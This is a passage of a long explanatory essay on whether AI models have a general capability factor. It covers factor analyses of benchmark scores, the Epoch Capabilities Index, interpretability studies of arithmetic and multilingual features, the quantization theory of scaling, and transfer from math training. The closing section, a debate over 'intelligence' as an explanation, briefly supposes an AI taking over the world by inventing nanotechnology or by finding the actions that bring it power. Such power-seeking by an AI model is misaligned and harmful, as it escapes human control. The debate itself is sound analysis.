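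Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of a much larger sample, 591 models, on 12 tests. Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, but one factor alone didn't fit the data well, so they added a weaker second factor for domain knowledge, reading and writing. Although Gignac had defended g in people, he and Ilić thought "achievement" described the models' scores better than "intelligence", because the tests seemed to measure mostly acquired knowledge. They found little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

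Most later studies have also found one dominant factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports one across tasks in Danish, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one across ten widely used benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a dominant factor and up to two smaller ones beyond what chance would produce. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found a somewhat weaker general component.

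| Study | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, HELM tasks | Standard and Bayesian factor analysis | Three correlated factors; the largest has 33% of the variance the tasks share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor with 65.6% of the variance, plus a weaker factor |
| *Danoliteracy* | Eight sets of Danish tasks | Principal components | First component with 75% |
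| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least eight scores | Principal components | First component with about half; second borderline |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring | One factor with 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation* | WILD, a dataset of benchmark results | Principal components | First component with almost 70%; up to three above chance |
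| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | First component with 90% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because the studies used different numbers of tests, but Krakauer's 90% is still impressive. By the formula above, it implies an average correlation of about 0.88 among the five benchmarks, while a human g factor that explains 50% of the variance in ten tests implies an average of about 0.44.

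But a very mixed sample can produce high correlations by itself. If psychologists tested a group of toddlers and professors on algebra and vocabulary, the correlation between the two scores would be close to 1. Krakauer's models range from Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, to much stronger systems such as OpenAI's o1-preview.

### Removing the effect of time

Krakauer checked how much of the correlation comes from newer models being better at everything. His five benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and advanced science (GPQA Diamond). For each, he fitted a straight line to scores against release dates, then replaced every score with its distance above or below the line. After this adjustment, a model counts as good at mathematics only if it scores higher than expected for its release date.

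Release dates accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on individual benchmarks. With their effect removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. The tendency of newer models to be better at everything therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks in the same category. Epoch AI warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises these numbers. A 2025 model will outscore GPT-2, which came out in 2019, on nearly any test, but different tests may well rank models from the same year in different orders.

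Krakauer thinks the general factor has become weaker. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the change to developers starting to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before they answer. This is plausible, but each group contains only seven models, so a few unusual ones can change the result a lot. He also finds a possible second factor in the most recent period, but only four models from that period have enough scores, which is too few for a significance test.

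Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the average is −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this pattern, though Krakauer reads it as evidence that models get better at one thing at the expense of another, and compares them to Minsky's society of mind. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero, so positive remainders have to be offset by negative ones. Five equally variable remainders that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whether or not the models face trade-offs.

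The correlations that Krakauer adjusted only for time are better evidence of separate clusters of ability. School arithmetic and programming correlate at 0.90, and competition mathematics and advanced science at 0.86, but school arithmetic and advanced science correlate at only 0.47. Models therefore seem to have some narrower groups of abilities beneath the general factor, much as people do.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

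Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, which almost never happens with AI. Developers stop reporting results on old benchmarks once models get nearly everything right, and old models rarely take new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised a way around this, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula for the score of a model m on a benchmark b is

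score(m, b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is also its score on the index.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much stronger models should score nearly 100%, and much weaker ones nearly 0%. Psychologists use similar formulas to compare students who sat different exams.

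Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. The ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21, and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an index of 150 has an α(C − D) of 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, on ARC-AGI, which gives it an expected score of 72%. Its expected score on WeirdML is 59%. A model with an index of 140 has an expected score of 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML.

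Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Overlapping results allow comparisons between models that took different sets of tests. If an old model took an easy and a medium benchmark, and a new model took the medium one and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark put both models and all three benchmarks on one scale.

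The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, much as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The current version of the index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

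For an earlier measure, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) assumed a relationship between performance and the computing power used in training. Ho and colleagues don't assume one, and they don't use release dates, so the steady rise of their index over time is a result rather than an assumption.

They assume that one number can describe a model, which they admit is false. If one model has a higher C than another, the formula predicts that it will do better on every benchmark. How much this matters depends on how large the resulting errors are. The predictions account for an average of 81% of the variance in actual results on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

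Ho and colleagues also compared their capability score with time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The score accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This suggests that combining benchmarks captures something that single benchmarks measure less well, though some of the agreement must come from both measures rising over the same years.

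The index only partly answers the objection that any single scale needs arbitrary weights. Epoch AI doesn't set the weights by hand, but its choice of benchmarks affects them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though no model's abilities had changed. They also think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A model that excels in one narrow field may get a low index, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ*, so results from that field are more useful to someone choosing a model for it.

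### What a second dimension captures

Some of the index's errors follow a pattern. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern using principal component analysis. The second component gives positive weights to tests of agents (systems that carry out tasks such as operating a computer) and negative weights to tests of vision and very difficult mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

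Claudiness is much weaker than the general component and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. Also, where a model had no result on a benchmark, Epoch AI estimated the score from the most similar models, which could make the data look more orderly than they are. Still, Claudiness matches what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities, so it probably isn't just noise.

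### Why models' scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general component, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires completely separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

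Large language models looked deep when they first became popular, because learning to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. AlphaGo looked contingent, because its superhuman ability at Go was no use for anything else. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on programming and its models became excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

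Developers can also work directly on improving benchmark scores, which has no close equivalent in the schools Spearman studied. If several companies train for the same well-known benchmarks, the scores may rise together even when the abilities behind them have little in common. Companies also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect general improvements to be enough. But this isn't conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks might also help a model with others.

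Model size is another possible cause. In the HELM data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, so size could account for about half of the variance in comprehension. In Ilić and Gignac's larger sample, size accounted for only 25% of the variance in the general factor. Better methods matter too. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, although their estimates range from no fall to a factor of 50. Even if size is a cause, a larger network might contain a better core, or it might just have room for more modules.

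Shared training data alone can't explain why AI models' scores on different tests are correlated. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text that cover law, chemistry and programming, which could explain why they tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. But something all models share equally can't explain why some are better than others, just as a core that works equally well in everyone can't produce g. Data can contribute to the correlations only if some models get more or better data, or learn more from the same data. None of these studies changed the data while keeping everything else fixed, so they can't show how much it contributes.

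The choice of benchmarks could explain much of the correlation between scores. The social scientist Blair Fix illustrates this with a simple model in *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist*, a post on his blog, Economics from the Top Down. He imagines thousands of tasks in a row, with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours. Tasks 100 places apart then correlate at about 0.37, and tasks 500 places apart at less than 0.01. A tester who chose ten neighbouring tasks would find a very strong general factor, while one who chose ten tasks spread far apart would find almost none.

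Fix concludes that general intelligence is an artefact of measurement, and that differences in people's average performance would almost disappear if a test covered enough tasks. This follows only if correlations between distant tasks fade to nearly zero, as they do in his model, but Spearman found that quite different mental tests do correlate. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.40, the spread of people's averages would never fall below about 63% of the spread on a single task. Fix is right, though, that intelligence tests leave out most of what people do, including music, sport and cooking.

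The same doubt applies to AI. All ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* load heavily on the general factor, but the paper treats this partly as a limitation, because many of them may be measuring the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement between Burnell's three factors and Ilić's single one partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities. Krakauer's results also show that the general factor can depend heavily on which tests are included. When he added a harder test of general knowledge, MMLU-Pro, the first component fell from 90% of the variance to 62%. MMLU-Pro had a correlation of only 0.04 with programming. But only nine models had taken all six tests, so the smaller sample may account for some of the drop.

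Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they couldn't have been trained on, to see whether their scores still correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks count as unusual. The evidence could also be biased, because people pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models do badly.

The answer matters for forecasts even if scores continue to rise together. If they rise together only because developers pay for each gain separately, broad progress would last only as long as developers could afford all of those gains.

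## Whether brains and AI models use shared or separate mechanisms

A mind with one central mechanism and a mind with hundreds of overlapping modules can produce the same test scores, so researchers also study the mechanisms directly. They look at which abilities people lose after an injury to part of the brain, how altering an AI model's internal activity changes its behavior, and whether training a model on one subject improves it at others.

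### Brain damage and blindness

Some people who suffer damage to one region of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, can no longer tell faces apart but can usually still tell other objects apart. Doctors call this condition prosopagnosia, and some people are born with it. A general mechanism for recognising things might also explain it, because all faces have much the same layout and the mechanism might simply fail on them first. But in a much rarer condition, people lose the ability to recognise objects and can still recognise faces, which shouldn't happen if faces are just the hardest objects. Together, the two conditions are good evidence that the brain uses at least some separate mechanisms for recognising faces and other objects.

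*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, the post by DragonGod that distinguished compact from ensemble intelligence, cites both conditions. It also cites evidence that face recognition narrows in infancy. At six months, babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In another group of studies, Caucasian babies recognised familiar faces from several racial groups at three months, but only from their own group at nine months. DragonGod takes this as evidence against a fully general method of face recognition. The findings are at least as informative about where specialised machinery comes from, since the babies' ability narrowed towards the faces they saw most often.

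In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille and processing spoken words, so its function depends partly on which signals reach it. This suggests that a flexible learning process builds much of the brain's specialised machinery, though not that every region could learn every task. Braille and sight both involve fine spatial patterns, for example, so the visual cortex may be better suited to reading braille than to planning a holiday.

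Other parts of the brain seem to help with almost anything difficult. The neuroscientist John Duncan describes a "multiple-demand" network of regions that become active during many kinds of hard tasks. This network could plausibly carry out the general executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory of g. However, a brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so two tasks can activate the same region but use different circuits within it.

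DragonGod concludes that the human brain is an ensemble of mechanisms, partly inherited and partly built by practice, and that this makes an efficient, compact algorithm for general intelligence less likely to exist. The second conclusion is weaker than the first, as DragonGod admits. Our ancestors may have had ensemble brains long before they were human. Natural selection works through small changes, so it may have had no way to get from there to a different design, whereas engineers can start from scratch.

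### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Researchers can test AI models far more thoroughly than brains, because they can read and change any number inside a model and run it again. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this access to study how language models do simple sums. They found that the models had neither learned a proper method, such as adding in columns, nor memorised the answers.

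The study covered four models released between 2021 and 2024, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3. In a typical test, the researchers gave a model the problem 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model became less likely to answer 158, the component mattered. By repeating this, they found a circuit, or set of connected parts, that accounted for 96% of the smaller Llama model's performance on these problems.

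Neurons are the simple units that make up each layer of the network, and about 200 of them in each of the model's later layers, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Each of these neurons worked like a rule of thumb. For example, one was very active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the model's scores for the numbers in that range.

Several such rules can together give the answer, though none does alone. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three.

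An automatic check matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule, although it accepted fairly loose matches. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. Subtraction and multiplication, for example, depend on overlapping but different sets of neurons, so even "arithmetic" is partly a summary of several mechanisms in these models.

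The rules also accumulated gradually during training, and early on they already explained most of the model's correct answers. If Ruthenis is right, machinery should instead assemble out of sight and then suddenly take over, although simple sums may not need a core. The problems used whole numbers up to about 1,000, and the models had to answer immediately. Today's models are much stronger and often write out their working, so their written steps may follow a proper method even if each small step still depends on rules of thumb.

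### Concepts that work in several languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. According to one reader's review of the paper, this model also added numbers with something like a lookup table. It had a feature (a recognisable pattern of internal activity) for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this feature favoured answers ending in 5.

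The result for language was different. Anthropic investigated whether Claude had separate systems for French and Chinese or one system for both, and its summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that English, French and Chinese share some features. The researchers could also change each part of a request independently. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small", they could make it give a synonym instead, give the opposite of "hot", or reply in another language. The reviewer notes that switching from opposites to synonyms took about the same amount of force in each language. One would expect this if all the languages used the same mechanism for opposites.

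*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found that they developed shared representations even when no language dominated. This is evidence against the explanation that models translate everything into English because it dominates the training text. Changing a small set of features in the final layers was enough to change the language of the answer.

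This is good evidence of shared mechanisms, but languages are a favourable case because French and Chinese texts describe the same world. A model that stored every fact once per language would waste much of its capacity. Chemistry and poetry have less in common, so a model would save less capacity by sharing mechanisms between them.

### A workspace that many tasks use

Some neuroscientists think the brain combines specialised processes with a small shared workspace. On this theory, most processes run separately and outside awareness, while the workspace holds whatever a person is currently thinking about and makes it available to many of those processes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude models have developed something similar. Their claim is about how the models use information, not whether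 the models have experiences.

To find the workspace, the researchers calculated, for each word in a model's vocabulary, which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts so that each pattern would reflect the word in general rather than one use of it. They could then see which words were active inside the model and swap one for another.

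In one example, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but the pattern for "spider" was active inside the model. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unspoken step like this, swapping the pattern for that step produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

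A better test of sharing is whether one swap works for many questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" and asked for the country's capital, its language and its continent. Each answer changed to the correct one for China. They ran 192 such trials, using 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap worked in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Models may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the method may fail to find the right patterns for them.

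The workspace was small but important. It typically had about 25 patterns active at once, which accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. In another experiment, the researchers split the representation of an unspoken concept into a part inside the workspace and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. The outside part's rate fell to 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the workspace.

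Claude hardly needed the workspace for many tasks. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

They also suppressed the strongest patterns in Sonnet 4.5's workspace and tested it on fourteen kinds of task. It did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage and judging whether a text was positive or negative. On translation, analogies and questions with several steps, it did much worse than Haiku 4.5 under heavy suppression. Its performance on school arithmetic problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

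These experiments are evidence that a model isn't just a collection of isolated, specialized mechanisms, because questions about capitals and questions about languages use the same representation of a country. But a model could hold intermediate results in a shared place without using a shared process to compute them. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the workspace in that order, but rules of thumb like the ones in Llama could have produced each of them.

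Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found neatly separated modules outside the workspace either. They experimented only on Anthropic's models, though *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

### How separate skills can produce a smooth curve

Language models' loss, their average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls along a smooth curve as developers make the models larger and train them on more text. Growth in a single quantity could explain this curve, but Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that learning many separate skills could also produce it.

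They suppose that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and call these skills quanta. A skill might be recalling a particular fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. Some skills help with prediction much more often than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first. If k is a skill's position in this order, the model needs it with a frequency proportional to

k^(−(a+1))

where a is a positive number. If a is 0.5, the model needs the 4th skill one-eighth as often as the 1st, and the 100th one-thousandth as often.

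Once the model has learned n skills, any loss it could still remove comes from the skills it lacks. In the simplest version, every prediction depends on one skill and every skill reduces the loss by the same amount when it applies. Adding up the frequencies of the missing skills then gives approximately

∫ k^(−(a+1)) dk, from n to infinity = n^(−a) ÷ a

Since a is fixed, the remaining loss falls in proportion to n^(−a). With a = 0.5, a model has to learn four times as many skills to halve it:

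| Skills learned | Share of predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% |
| 400 | 3.8% |
| 1,600 | 1.9% |

The theory also relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, then a model needs four times as many parameters to hold four times as many skills. The amount of text must grow by more than that, because it must include enough examples of even the rarest of those skills. With a = 0.5, the 400th skill is eight times rarer than the 100th, so a model needs eight times as much text to learn 400 skills as to learn 100.

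Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. The network made almost no progress on a subtask for a while, then learned it quite suddenly. Because it learned each subtask at a different time, the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicts.

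The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, loss fell with model size at a rate that implies a value of about 0.083 for a. At that value, a model would need more than 4,000 times as many skills to halve the remaining loss. The researchers then grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions by which parameters affected them, as a rough way of finding its skills. The group sizes implied a value of 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That fits both 0.083 and 0.44, and at 0.44 a model would need only five times as many skills to halve the loss.

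"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" calls its assumption that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest". In the Pythia family of language models, predictions of most individual words improved at several model sizes, not just one. This fits the theory if most words depend on several skills, but gradual learning may be a simpler explanation.

Later work has modified the theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of skills from the structure of the training data, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still applies the theory to cases where new text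 is scarce. Training on the same text again provides no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

The original theory also treats skills as independent. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) allow one skill to depend on another. For example, identifying a noun phrase is useful in many contexts, while finding a particular kind of bug in a program is a rare skill that builds on many others. They show that loss can still fall along the same kind of curve if the more specialised skills are more numerous but individually rarer, in the right proportion.

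In one experiment, a network learned 64 small independent tasks. It learned each one abruptly, but the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as spread out as the fall for a typical task. When a task combined two calculations, its loss could fall in two steps, one for each calculation.

A forecaster therefore can't tell from a smooth curve whether a model is improving one mechanism or adding thousands. Sudden gains on particular tasks may also not show up in the curve. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could predict when a model will acquire an ability by estimating how often the ability would help it predict the training text. That would be hard to estimate for an ability like running a company, which depends on many skills at once.

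### Whether training in one field improves others

Testing whether skills transfer distinguishes the two views better than the shape of a curve does, because only the view that general intelligence is one basic thing predicts that training a model in mathematics will make it better at most other things.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by imitation, from worked solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned by reinforcement: it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The researchers then tested both on subjects they hadn't trained on:

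| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
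| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at competition mathematics, but only the one that learned by reinforcement improved on all the other tests. The copy that learned by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. The researchers also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models from other developers. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields, but the models trained by reinforcement transferred more than those trained by imitation.

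The failures show that a model can get better at mathematics without getting better at everything. They don't rule out a shared core, because training by imitation may have improved the core while damaging other parts of the model. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal activity more than reinforcement learning did, which fits this explanation.

The successes are also hard to interpret. Both copies scored more than six times as high as the original model on the planning test, which suggests that the original had some of the ability but couldn't present its answers properly. Without that test, the reinforcement copy's average gain on reasoning tests outside mathematics falls from about 21 points to about 10, compared with 26 points in mathematics. Its score for following instructions rose by less than one point. Overall, the gains do transfer, but they shrink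 as tasks become less like mathematics. This fits partly shared mechanisms better than a single core, though results from one 14-billion-parameter model can't settle the question for much larger ones.

Breadth can also help a model learn a narrow skill. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to work out whether 16 particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. When they trained 40 networks on this task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When they added four easier tasks, each using four of the 16 digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task. A network could solve it by combining the answers to the easier ones. A system can therefore need broad training even if it has no general core, because one skill may depend on others.

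The researchers call this task contrived, and point out that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. They also tried to remove some skills from their networks while keeping others, which was often difficult because the same neurons helped with both. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could without losing the skill they wanted to keep, the network could often recover part of the skill they wanted to delete. The overlap varied a lot between networks. Mechanisms that do different jobs can therefore share neurons, which makes it hard to count them as separate modules.

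### The learner and the system it builds

Much of this evidence makes more sense if one separates a learning process from the system it produces. The basic procedure for training a language model is simple. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. The procedure includes no instructions specific to arithmetic or French. But after enough repetitions, it has produced thousands of rules of thumb for arithmetic, as well as concepts that work in several languages.

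Both sides can therefore be partly right. The bitter lesson is mainly about the learning procedure, which can be simple and still work in many fields. Hanson's claim that general ability requires many good modules is mainly about the finished system.

A reader of *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* suggested why this combination might suit our world. The reader thinks that simple laws underlie the world, but accidents of history have made its parts differ. The reader compares this to a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes. The plain has plenty of structure, but someone looking for its highest point still has to find and climb each spike separately. The best strategy might then be a general way of learning specialised methods.

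The location of the learning process also matters. A person's learning process is part of the brain and keeps working throughout life. A language model's main learning process is a separate program that its developers run, and for most models it stops before release. Better training methods can improve many abilities, but only once developers train a model with them. A released model can still learn from the text it is given, such as the rules of a new game, but this usually leaves its parameters unchanged.

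A core in Ruthenis's sense would have to be inside the trained model and allow it to master an unfamiliar field without retraining. The workspace in Claude is the closest match in the experiments above, since flexible reasoning depends on it and routine processing mostly doesn't. But none of the fourteen tasks required the model to master a new field. A better test would suppress the workspace while a model tried to learn something unlike its training data, and check whether the model lost the ability to learn or only the ability to keep track of several steps.

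## Whether "more intelligent" explains anything or stands in for magic

Forecasters who say a future AI system will beat people because it is more intelligent usually can't say in advance how it will win. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu complained that such a forecast has no content. Several readers disagreed, and the debate gradually shifted from the word "intelligence" to a prediction that people can test.

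### Deleting the word

XiXiDu's post imitates an essay by Yudkowsky that made the same complaint about the word "emergence". XiXiDu suggests deleting "intelligence" from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes. If an AI is forecast to take over the world "by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology", the forecast can be shortened to "by inventing nanotechnology" and seems to lose nothing. XiXiDu also suggests replacing the word with "magic". In XiXiDu's view, "Superhuman magic is able to use the internet to gain physical manipulators" conveys exactly as much as the original sentence, even though it sounds absurd.

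XiXiDu accepts explanations that name a specific process. If someone says that a computer sorted a list with quicksort, a well-known sorting procedure, other people can check the steps and estimate how long a bigger list will take. They can't do either if they are told only that the computer sorted the list by thinking.

The deletion test proves less than it seems to. One reader pointed out that it works only because the sentence already specifies what the AI will do. Suppose the forecast is instead that an AI will take over by doing something no human can foresee. Very few unforeseeable actions would bring anyone closer to power, so the AI needs some ability to find the ones that would, and "intelligence" is a name for that ability. Another reader said the claim is that the AI has no better physical means of acting than anyone else but is better at working out what to do with them. This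 claim has content because it would be false if the AI won only by controlling more robots.

### Cheetahs and generals

The best-known reply came from Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, who compared "intelligent" to "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast tells us that it didn't win through a head start, lazy rivals or cheating. A biologist could explain the speed by the cheetah's muscles and metabolism, but the simpler explanation is still informative. Similarly, saying that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won battles because he was intelligent tells us that he didn't win through luck, larger numbers or better weapons.

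Alexander thinks an explanation is empty only when it explains something by another thing on the same level, as in Molière's joke about a doctor who says opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. An explanation doesn't have to reach the most basic level. No one complains when historians explain the First World War without discussing the electrons in the assassin's brain.

This answers XiXiDu's general charge, but the comparison has a weakness. A biologist can time a cheetah before a race and use the result to predict how it will do. If the only evidence of Lee's intelligence is that he won, then "he won because he was intelligent" explains no more than the doctor's account of opium does.

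XiXiDu narrowed the criticism in a follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*. It describes how *Star Trek* writers typed "tech" wherever they needed a way out of a plot problem and left science consultants to fill in the words. XiXiDu granted that "intelligence" has some explanatory power but said it was too vague for estimating how likely an AI is to gain an advantage, or how large that advantage would be.

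A reader replied that a vague statement can still be true and important. Telling someone that their lost keys still exist won't help them find the keys, but it would matter a great deal if the keys had been destroyed. That seems right, and it is compatible with XiXiDu's narrower point. "Machines will be more intelligent than people" may be important, but a forecaster can't get the probability of any particular disaster from it.

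### Telling a brilliant general from a lucky one

The commenter who had objected to treating "being smarter" as an ontologically basic property saw a problem in Alexander's example. A simple simulation of the battle could include the number of soldiers and represent better weapons as a higher rate of fire. But the commenter knew of no way to measure tactical ability except to have generals fight repeatedly and see who wins, and lucky generals also win.

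Suppose a general wins four battles in a row against equally able commanders and claims to be a genius. He had an even chance of winning each battle, so one in sixteen such generals would win all four by luck alone.

Alexander replied that if the general was equally likely to be skilled or merely lucky at the start, there is now a 93% chance that he is skilled. (The exact figure is 94%, since a general who always wins is sixteen times as likely to produce this record as an ordinary one.) The sceptical commenter asked how common the supposed skill was, and whether any general had it at all. The answers make a large difference. Suppose that one general in twenty is brilliant, and that a brilliant general wins 80% of even battles rather than all of them. After n straight wins, the chance that a general is brilliant is

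0.05 × 0.8ⁿ ÷ (0.05 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ)

| Straight wins | Half of generals are brilliant and always win | One in twenty is brilliant and wins 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 26% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 94% |

Under the second set of assumptions, a general needs twelve victories to justify as much confidence in his skill as Alexander's first four did, and very few commanders fight twelve evenly matched battles. He suggested looking at other evidence too, such as the general's grades at West Point, his skill at war games, and whether he won through luck, such as a meteorite hitting the enemy's headquarters. The sceptic warned that people see talent everywhere in a man who is famous for winning, and that ambitious men encourage them to. Investment companies exploit a similar mistake by starting many funds, quietly closing the bad ones and advertising the rest. If each fund has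 an even chance of beating the market each year by luck alone, a company with 32 funds can expect one to beat it five years running.

A third reader suggested writing predictions down beforehand. A general who predicts where the enemy line will break is much less likely to look brilliant by luck than one who explains his victory afterwards.

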